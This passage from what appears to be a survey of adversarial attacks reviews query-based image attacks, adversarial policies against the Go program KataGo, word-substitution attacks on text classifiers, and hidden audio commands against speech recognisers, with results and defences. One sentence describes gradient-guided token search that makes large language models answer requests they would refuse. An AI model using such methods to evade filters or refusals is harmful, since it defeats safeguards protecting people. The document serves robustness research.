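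Squares suit convolutional networks because they hold more complete filter positions than a strip of the same area. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete positions of a 3-by-3 filter, while a 3-by-12 strip contains only 10. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries, compared with 73 for squares of constant colour.

On 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 0.05, the untargeted attack had these results:

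| Network | Average queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 197 | 24 | 0.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 73 | 11 | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 31 | 1 | 0.0% |

The stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. But these networks had no defence, and the perturbation budget was about three times the usual 4/255.

Query attacks are useful even to a tester who has the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit network from Madry and colleagues with changes of up to 2.0 in L2 norm, which it was not trained to resist. Its robust accuracy was 59.8% under PGD with 100 random restarts but 16.7% under Square Attack. PGD failed because of gradient masking, which doesn't affect an attack that never uses gradients.

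### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

Many systems return only a label, and a small change to an image usually doesn't alter it. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph. For a targeted attack, it starts from a real image of the target class.

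At each step, the attack moves the image a short random distance sideways, without changing its distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer to the original. It keeps the new image only if the label is still wrong. It also adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, as would happen if the boundary were flat.

The final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks, but the search took an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, whereas DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues point out that a nearly invisible perturbation takes far fewer queries than full convergence. They also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities. Those were harder to fool, and some of the altered images had slightly noticeable noise.

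HopSkipJump makes better use of the labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three operations:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the original and a misclassified image. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the distance.
2. Send B copies of the boundary image, each with a small random nudge u, and average the nudges, counting those that give a wrong label as +u and the rest as −u.
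3. Move in the averaged direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and search for the boundary again.

Boundary Attack discards failed nudges, but here they also help to find the direction. With B = 100 on a CIFAR-10 image and a roughly flat boundary, the averaged direction has an expected cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, nearly eight times that of a random direction. An attack can therefore succeed with fewer queries than a single full gradient would take, because it needs only a direction that is clearly better than chance and can correct its errors in the next round.

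With 1,000 queries per image, HopSkipJump kept the perturbation within 8/255 for about 70% of its untargeted CIFAR-10 examples. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Targeted attacks still needed many queries. On ImageNet, the median L2 change after 1,000 queries was 9.75 for untargeted attacks and 71.99 for targeted ones.

*ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries needed for the binary searches. To compare two directions, it tries both at the same distance from the original. If only one of them fools the network, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to find exactly where the boundary lies along either one.

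### Query limits and detection

A limit on queries per minute may only slow an attacker down. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 20,000 queries take about 11 minutes and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A limit on the total number of queries is more effective. A cap of 100 would stop HopSkipJump, but Square Attack could still succeed if the service returns scores, since it needs a median of only 11 queries on ResNet-50.

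A service can also look for signs of an attack in its traffic, since few ordinary users send hundreds of nearly identical pictures. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that checking each query against earlier ones stopped existing attacks. It also considers attackers who know about the defence and disguise their queries, for example by changing the brightness or scaling the pixel values. One gradient-estimating attack worked better with these two changes than with its original random noise, so tests of such a detector need to include disguised queries. The detector offers little protection against someone who prepares the example on a borrowed substitute model and submits it once.

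### Training an opponent for a Go program

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns it reward. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can target: the environment and the agent's observations, rewards, actions and policy. Attacks on observations add a perturbation to what the agent sees, much like the image attacks above. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) attacked Go-playing agents by training an opponent to play against them, without altering their observations.

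The attack targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo uses a convolutional network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to look ahead. Search is measured in "visits" per move. The attacker could run the network on any position but could not read its weights or compute gradients through it. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

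The attacker's network started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training started against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions with more search, because an untrained network would lose every game against the full program.

The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game,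 often until one move before the capture.

The ring attacker won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo playing without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, so the attack is practical only for someone who can run a copy of the target, not through an online service with a query limit.

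Without further training, the same attacker that beat KataGo also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A human expert learned its strategy by studying the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### How the defended versions fared

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved program and two defended versions of their own. They had trained one of these through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and built the other with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network.

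| Defended version | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the other attackers in the table used variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to defend against.

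The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and training it further did not help. The 42% came from a different attacker, which had used 26% as much computation as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attacker took little computation, so a test that only replays old attacks would have made all these programs look far safer than they were.

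The transformer result is evidence that convolution is not the cause. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. But the transformer had the same weakness, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, the training method these programs share. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges.

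## Text: changing words without changing the meaning

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness imperceptibly, but any change to a text is visible, and replacing one word may reverse the correct label. An attack on a text classifier therefore has to fool the network without changing how people would label the text. Most published success rates measure only whether the network was fooled.

### Why a gradient step lands between words

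As with the LSTM review classifier, a gradient step moves a word's embedding to a point that almost never corresponds to a word. Rounding to the nearest word works badly. Any step shorter than half the distance to the closest other word rounds back to the original word. A longer step may leave the small region where the gradient is reliable, and it may end near a word with an unrelated meaning.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested FGSM followed by rounding on film reviews. This fooled a convolutional network on 25.7% to 36.2% of them and an LSTM on 25.0% to 31.5%, while the paper's own attack fooled the same networks on 80% to 91%. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) tried to force a chosen word into a summary by optimising the embeddings freely and rounding at the end, but this failed on all 100 texts. Papernot and colleagues' word-by-word attack avoids rounding, but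 it takes no account of meaning and so replaced "I" with "Excellent".

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) points out that rounding would not be enough even if it worked. Image attacks can spread tiny changes over every pixel, but a sentence with every word swapped for a close neighbour would look odd to any reader. Text attacks therefore have to change only a few words.

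### Rank, replace, filter, stop

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, shows the procedure that most word-level attacks share. It needs the network's probabilities but not its weights:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct label's probability falls.
2. Take the most influential word and list its nearest synonyms.
3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence's meaning too much.
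4. Try the rest on the network. If any of them flips the label, keep the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the probability most and move on to the next word.

Suppose a network gives "The script is clumsy and the ending drags" a 0.94 probability of being negative. (All the scores in this example are invented.) Deleting "clumsy" lowers the probability to 0.61, deleting "drags" lowers it to 0.72, and deleting "script" or "ending" hardly matters. The attack skips common words such as "the", so it starts with "clumsy":

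| Word | Replacement | Filter | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | clumsiness | fails, a noun | not tried |
| clumsy | awkward | passes | 0.75 |
| clumsy | ungainly | passes | 0.66 |
| drags | pulls | fails, wrong meaning | not tried |
| drags | lags | passes | 0.41 |
| drags | crawls | passes | 0.46 |

No replacement for "clumsy" flips the label, so the attack keeps "ungainly". Both remaining replacements for "drags" then flip the label. If the meaning filter scores "crawls" as closer to the original, the attack uses it even though "lags" lowers the probability further. The result, "The script is ungainly and the ending crawls", changes two of the eight words. The attack took 13 queries: one for the original, eight with a word deleted and four with replacements.

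The meaning filter uses a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and compares two sentences by the cosine similarity of their lists. The attack also depends heavily on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT, a transformer, was still 68.3% accurate on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack.

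### How other attacks choose their changes

HotFlip, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), uses the gradient without rounding. It represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing character a to b moves the 1, so the estimated rise in the loss is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the two entries that change. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single flips, and one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for all of them. HotFlip then searches for flips that work well together, recomputing the gradient after each one. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network move a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

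Misspellings are especially effective against networks that read whole words. Such a network has a fixed dictionary and gives every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so one typo can hide a word from the network while a person still reads it easily. DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, ranks words and then misspells the top ones. One of its rankings replaces each word with "unknown" and measures the change in the output. Another, the temporal tail score, suits recurrent networks:

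score of word i = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

Here F is the network's score for a piece of text, so the formula measures how much the score changes when word i is added to the words after it. Choosing words by this ranking lowered an LSTM's accuracy on news items to 21.3%, while choosing them by gradient size left it at 48.5%. A likely reason is that the gradient describes the effect of a small change to an embedding, whereas a misspelling replaces the whole embedding.

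TextBugger changes both characters and whole words. For each important word, it tries inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a similar-looking one, and replacing the word with a related one. It keeps whichever change lowers the correct label's probability most. Choosing related words takes care, because some embeddings place "worst" close to "better", as Li and colleagues found.

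Alzantot and colleagues choose replacement words using embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart, then use a language model to remove words that don't suit the context. Their genetic attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text. In each round it combines pairs of the more successful versions, taking each word at random from one or the other, and then replaces one more word. This lets it find combinations that a word-by-word search would miss.

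### Results on convolutional and recurrent classifiers

The table gives one result per attack and network. For HotFlip, TextBugger and the genetic attack, the accuracy under attack is calculated from the published success rate with the earlier conversion formula. This assumes that the success rate counts only texts the network classified correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Network | Texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Share changed |
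|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Character CNN feeding an LSTM | News | 91.7% | 1.7% | about 4% of characters |
| DeepWordBug | Character CNN | News | 90.0% | 30.8% | about 5% of characters |
| DeepWordBug | Word LSTM | News | 90.5% | 21.3% | about 74% of words |
| TextBugger | CNN | Film reviews | 89.4% | 8.5% | 4.2% of words |
| TextBugger | LSTM | Film reviews | 90.7% | 12.1% | 6.9% of words |
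| Genetic attack | LSTM | Film reviews | 90% | 2.7% | 14.7% of words |

The original paper states the budget as 30 character edits, so the 74% is easy to miss. DeepWordBug makes one edit per word and doesn't stop when the label flips, so it misspells about 30 of the 41 words in an average news item. Gao and colleagues illustrate the size of the change with spam emails, where 30 words are only 16% of the text.

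Jin and colleagues ran the same attack on the same kinds of text, so their experiments allow a better comparison of architectures. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack, with the share of words changed in brackets.

| Texts (average length in words) | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 78.0% → 2.8% (14.3%) | 80.7% → 3.1% (14.9%) | 86.0% → 11.5% (16.7%) |
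| Long film reviews (215) | 89.2% → 0.0% (3.5%) | 89.8% → 0.3% (5.1%) | 90.9% → 13.6% (6.1%) |
| Business reviews (152) | 93.8% → 1.1% (8.3%) | 96.0% → 2.1% (10.6%) | 97.0% → 6.6% (13.9%) |
| News topics (43) | 91.5% → 1.5% (15.2%) | 91.3% → 3.8% (18.6%) | 94.2% → 12.5% (22.0%) |
| Fake news (885) | 96.7% → 15.9% (11.0%) | 94.0% → 16.4% (10.1%) | 97.8% → 19.3% (11.7%) |

The LSTM did better than the convolutional network on all five datasets, but never by more than 2.3 points. In TextBugger, the LSTM also did better on film reviews, but on abusive comments the attack fooled it 94.8% of the time and the convolutional network 82.5%. These differences are too small and inconsistent to guide a choice between the two designs. BERT resisted the attacks better throughout, though it had also learned from far more text before its training on these tasks.

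The attacks transferred weakly between models. The WordLSTM was still 84.9% accurate on long reviews altered to fool the WordCNN, and the WordCNN was 74.9% accurate on those altered to fool the WordLSTM.

Training on altered texts has had mixed results. It cut HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, and Jin and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short reviews. Alzantot and colleagues saw no benefit on new reviews, although their retrained network correctly classified nearly all the altered reviews in its training set.

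### Translation and summarisation

A translator or summariser outputs a sentence, so the attacker needs a different goal. Cheng and colleagues attacked LSTM systems with two goals. One was to change the output word at every position, and the other was to make one to three chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. After every gradient step, they moved each embedding back to that of the nearest real word. They also used a penalty that favours leaving most words unchanged, much like the one that left whole frames unchanged in the video attack.

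| Goal | Summaries: success | Words changed | Translations: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change every position | 84.2–86.0% | 2.2–2.9 | 89.4% | 3.5 |
| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two keywords | 87.6–96.5% | 5.0–5.6 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three keywords | 37.4–43.0% | 8.9–9.4 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

The sentences for translation average 11.5 words, so 3.5 changes affect about 30% of a sentence. The first goal is easier to meet than it sounds, because a word may reappear at a different position. For example, one original summary and its altered version both end in "the world".

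A more serious problem is that some of these outputs are reasonable responses to the altered input. The attack got "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a German translation by putting the word "dog" into the English sentence. It got "police arrest" into a summary by changing "north korea is entering its fourth winter" to "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter". Translating "dog" as "Hund" is correct, so these cases don't meet the definition of an adversarial example.

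Cheng and colleagues argue that the altered sentences keep their meaning, since an automatic sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of them. But a news sentence can keep its neutral tone while its subject changes completely. The language also deteriorated by their own measurements. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability, rose from 102 to 352 on one dataset when the attack inserted two keywords.

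### Does the meaning survive?

The papers that introduced these attacks usually included a small human study with encouraging results. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers gave altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time. In Jin and colleagues' study, judges gave the original and altered versions of short reviews the same label in 92% of cases. But a text can keep its label and still change in meaning. When Alzantot's volunteers compared the original and altered reviews on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), their average rating was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale.

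In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals.

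They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people did, on average, agree that the meaning survived. Replacement words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, whole sentences needed 0.98, and the changes could not add grammar errors. On BERT, the success rate fell sharply:

| Texts | Original filters | Stricter filters |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
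| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The similarity limit on individual words had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on short reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.

The stricter rates may understate BERT's weakness, since the attack only swaps single words and its filters may reject some acceptable sentences. In one valid change, replacing "Skip the film" with "Skip the films" switched a negative review's classification to positive. Morris and colleagues tested only BERT this way, and convolutional and recurrent classifiers might do worse. The closest evidence for a convolutional network comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who found only 41 successful examples, or 2% of the correctly classified sentences, when they limited HotFlip to one or two close synonyms.

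Filters also distort comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported 99.7% success for TextFooler against an LSTM on long reviews, compared with 97.0% for the genetic attack. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods TextFooler's filters, the genetic search did better, succeeding on 95.0% of short reviews compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's. TextFooler's advantage is that it needs far fewer queries, an average of 77 per text instead of 3,226.

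The largest human study is by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They showed 378 people a mix of original reviews and successful adversarial ones from nine word-level attacks, without saying which was which. Selected results:

| Source of the text | Given the correct label | Suspected of computer alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.78% | 21.43% |
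| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% | 60.33% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. However, people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. The last three attacks named in the table choose replacements with a masked language model, which predicts words that fit a gap. Both "great" and "dreadful" fit the gap in "The acting was ___", which probably explains why people put so many of these texts in a different class. For TextFooler and the genetic attack, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

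Whether suspicion matters depends on the text's purpose. A spammer or a writer of fake news has to convince human readers, so a text that most people suspect is of little use to them. Someone who only wants an abusive comment to get past a filter may not care how it reads. In a robustness test, the correct label must stay the same, but an awkward sentence with an obvious label still exposes an error. The study probably overstates suspicion a little, because it sampled lightly and heavily altered texts equally, and people suspected heavily altered texts more often. It also covered only reviews of up to 50 words.

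Misspellings preserve the meaning better. People labelled 87.49% of news items correctly before HotFlip's changes and 85.71% after. For TextBugger, the figures were 95.5% and 94.9%. But a spelling checker can undo many of these changes. Across five sentiment classifiers, it cut TextBugger's success rate on long reviews from 70–100% to 21–32%. It corrected fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word substitutions, so an attacker who expects a spelling checker would use more of those.

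### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often gives the attacker less access to the target network. *LBA* (2026) replaces words with synonyms using only the network's top label and a small query budget. *Q-FAKER* (2025) sends the target no queries while it builds the text, and criticises earlier attacks for damaging names, for example by changing "frevert" to "frucg". *SEP-Attack* (2026) builds several candidate texts on a group of substitute models and counts a success if any candidate fools the target, so its success rate depends heavily on the number of candidates. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time.

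Other attacks target large language models used as classifiers. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write natural-sounding adversarial texts against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a language model may answer with a label outside the list it was given. It reports success rates of up to 50.81% with one query per text. But it counts any change of label as a success, so a switch from "Joy" to "Happy" would qualify even though the two labels mean much the same.

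*RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes how researchers have also applied gradient-guided token search, the idea behind HotFlip, to large language models. The search looks for added text that makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

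## Speech, medical data and sensor readings

Sound recordings, heart traces and logs of engine noise are all lists of measured numbers. As with pixels, an attacker can shift each number slightly in the direction of the gradient, without having to round the result to an actual word as in text. But the norms used for images don't reliably predict what people will notice in these signals. A faint hiss is easy to hear in a pause, a jagged heart trace looks wrong to a cardiologist, and nobody may ever look at an electricity meter's readings.

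### Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent speech recogniser. DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second, converts each frame into frequency features and passes them through an LSTM. For every frame, the network assigns a probability to each letter, the space and a "blank" that adds no letter.

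A spoken letter usually lasts several frames, so the system merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. Over three frames, "go" can appear in five ways, writing – for the blank: ggo, goo, go–, g–o and –go. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss adds up the probabilities of all such alignments:

CTC(x, t) = −ln Σ_π ∏ᵢ pᵢ(πᵢ)

Here π runs over the alignments that produce the text t, and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of the alignment's symbol at frame i. Suppose the probabilities of g, o and blank are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 in the first frame, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in the third. The five alignments then have probabilities of 0.168, 0.168, 0.021, 0.224 and 0.048. They add up to 0.629, so the loss is 0.46.

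Engineers train the recogniser by lowering this loss for the correct text. Carlini and Wagner used the attacker's text instead:

minimise ‖z‖₂² + c · CTC(x + z, t), with dBₓ(z) ≤ τ

The attacker doesn't have to decide which frame should carry which letter, because the loss covers every possible alignment. Each time the search succeeded, they lowered the loudness limit τ and continued until they found no further solution. They measured loudness in decibels relative to the recording:

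dBₓ(z) = 20 · log₁₀(max |zᵢ| / max |xᵢ|)

If the recording peaks at 10,000 and the perturbation at 282, the ratio of the peaks is 0.0282, or −31 dB. A perturbation one tenth as large would be at −51 dB.

For each of 100 recordings, the attack targeted ten wrong phrases, and DeepSpeech produced the exact phrase every time. The average perturbation was −31 dB, or about 2.8% of the recording's peak amplitude, and 95% of the perturbations were between −15 and −45 dB (about 18% to 0.6%). The paper describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original, which doesn't mean that people can't hear the difference. The figure fits a comparison of energy, which depends on the square of the amplitude, so 2.8% of the amplitude is only 0.08% of the energy.

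It was easier to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing from speech than to make it transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence. The first attack took a perturbation more than 45 dB quieter than the speech, and the second took one that was 20 dB quieter than the music on average.

The CTC loss unnecessarily keeps strengthening letters that are already right. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the alignment from a first successful attack and penalised only the frames where another symbol still scored higher. This reduced the average perturbation to −38 dB, but the attack worked reliably only against a greedy decoder, which picks the likeliest symbol in each frame. A beam-search decoder compares whole phrases and often produced only something close to the target. A tester therefore has to attack the decoder that the system uses.

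FGSM could cause spelling errors but could not produce a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the nonlinearity of the feature extraction and the many LSTM steps. A little random noise could undo their own adversarial examples. Making the examples survive such noise required perturbations about 10 dB louder, and surviving MP3 compression required about 15 dB.

### Hiding the noise under louder sounds

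A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard parts of a recording that listeners wouldn't hear. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to decide where to put a perturbation. They scaled the gradient at each moment and frequency by how much noise the thresholds still allowed.

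The attack targeted Kaldi, a toolkit in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds and a separate statistical model, a hidden Markov model, turns them into words. Word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the attacker's sentence, so a lower rate means a more successful attack. The rate was 1.43% without the hearing thresholds and 64.29% with them. Choosing the best timing for the hidden words lowered the second figure to 36.43%.

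Given up to 5,000 steps, the attack hid the exact sentence in 98 of 100 speech recordings, but only with the thresholds relaxed by 40 dB. Without relaxation, it succeeded on 91 of 100 pieces of music. In a listening test, 22 people made almost the same share of errors on original and altered speech (12.59% and 12.61%), and nobody understood the hidden sentence. When comparing sound quality directly, however, listeners usually rated the original higher.

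Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, added masking to the loss itself, with a penalty averaged over K frequencies:

(1/K) · Σₖ max(p_z(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

Here p_z(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k, and θₓ(k) is the level below which the recording masks it. A perturbation of 45 dB where the threshold is 40 dB adds 5 to the sum, while one of 15 dB where the threshold is 20 dB adds nothing. The attack first found a small perturbation that worked, then moved it below the thresholds without limiting its amplitude.

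The target was Lingvo, a recogniser with convolutional and LSTM layers. All 1,000 altered recordings produced exactly the chosen sentence, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the originals without an error. Listeners recruited online then compared these recordings with ones made by Carlini and Wagner's attack:

| Listeners' answer | Original | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
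| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. Listeners who heard an original and its masked version side by side picked the original 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The masked noise is therefore hard to notice in ordinary listening but not completely inaudible.

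### Playing the sound through a loudspeaker

All of these results come from feeding a file directly to the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, because the room adds echoes and the equipment changes the sound.

Attackers had already sent commands over the air by other means. Qin and colleagues describe earlier work that used newly synthesised sounds against older speech recognisers that did not use neural networks. CommanderSong, from 2018, hid commands in songs and worked over the air, but changed the songs noticeably. An attack by Yakura and Sakuma from the same year worked for phrases of two or three words, in one case with a perturbation louder than the original recording.

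Qin and colleagues optimised their perturbations over many simulated rooms, an approach described later for printed objects. In 100 new simulated rooms, these louder perturbations produced the exact sentence 63% to 65% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's examples and Qin and colleagues' own masked ones never worked. Adding the masking penalty lowered the success rate to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the examples did not yet work fully in real rooms. A report that an attack is inaudible and works when played aloud should therefore show both properties on the same recordings.

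### Whether an attack works on another recogniser

Commercial speech services rarely publish their weights, so many attacks on them rely on transfer, in which examples made on one model also fool another. Abdullah and colleagues tested transfer in their survey *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020). They trained copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, made 17,243 targeted examples on one copy and tested them on others. None produced the attacker's sentence. A second test with 239,968 PGD examples had the same result. Transfer failed even between copies that started from the same random seed. The researchers attribute this to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics processors carry out the training.

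Some adversarial examples transferred when the attacker sought only a small change to the transcript. When the target sentence was the recogniser's second choice, such as a near-identical wording, 6.5% of the quiet examples and 40% of the louder, high-confidence ones transferred.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues then looked for the cause in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. Changing parts of DeepSpeech made no difference, because transfer stayed at zero. They therefore built a toy recogniser for the spoken digits one to nine, retrained it with one change at a time, and measured targeted transfer between identically trained copies:

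| Version of the toy recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Original, with a plain recurrent layer | 42% |
| Trained layers replace the fixed frequency features | 60% |
| A convolutional layer replaces the recurrent layer | 88% |
| One label per clip replaces a letter per frame | 99% |
| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that recurrence can hinder an attack, because the convolutional version had about the same size and accuracy. However, it covers only targeted transfer. Someone with the weights could still attack the recurrent version, and results from a network that recognises nine spoken digits may not hold for a full speech recogniser.

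Other researchers dispute how general this failure to transfer is. *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that the earlier examples were fitted too closely to one DeepSpeech model, and that more robust perturbations might transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) reports targeted examples that transfer between recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech, and calls these models uniquely vulnerable.

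Attacks transfer much more easily between models that share an origin. Many organisations start from a public recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, a Transformer, and fine-tune it on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) created untargeted perturbations using public base models and applied them to fine-tuned versions without querying those versions. They kept the noise at least 27 dB below the speech, which limits each value of the perturbation to about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. Across four recognisers and three languages, the average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

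This doesn't contradict the DeepSpeech experiments, because those copies were trained separately and had to output one exact sentence. Here the models share most of their training, and any wrong words count as a successful attack. The 2020 survey had suggested that adversarial examples might transfer between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version.

Nafez and colleagues reduced the error rate under attack to 27.8% by fine-tuning on adversarial examples made against the base model and making two other changes to the training. They made one of these changes because a simpler version of the defence gave limited protection against attackers who know about it and use it to train their own copy of the model.

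Adversarial perturbations still transfer poorly between speech recognisers of unrelated designs in most tests. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found that perturbations made on recognisers trained with the CTC loss did not carry over to Whisper. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, found that most perturbations made on Whisper had little effect on CTC recognisers. Their own attack converts the speech into features, alters those and synthesises new audio from the result. It was more effective, with word error rates of about 40% on two of the CTC recognisers.

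They also tested defended versions of Whisper-small, using examples made on the undefended model. The figures are word error rates on English speech, with a range where there were several versions of adversarial training:

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% | 16.3% |
| VMI-FGSM, a momentum attack | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 42.0% |
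| Muting Whisper | 99.5% | 5.9–6.1% | 7.5% |
| Altered features | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% | 68.4% |

Muting Whisper uses a short sound that makes the recogniser stop transcribing immediately. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggested using a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, to defend against attacks that suppress the output. The results in the table support using this filter against Muting Whisper but not against the last attack.

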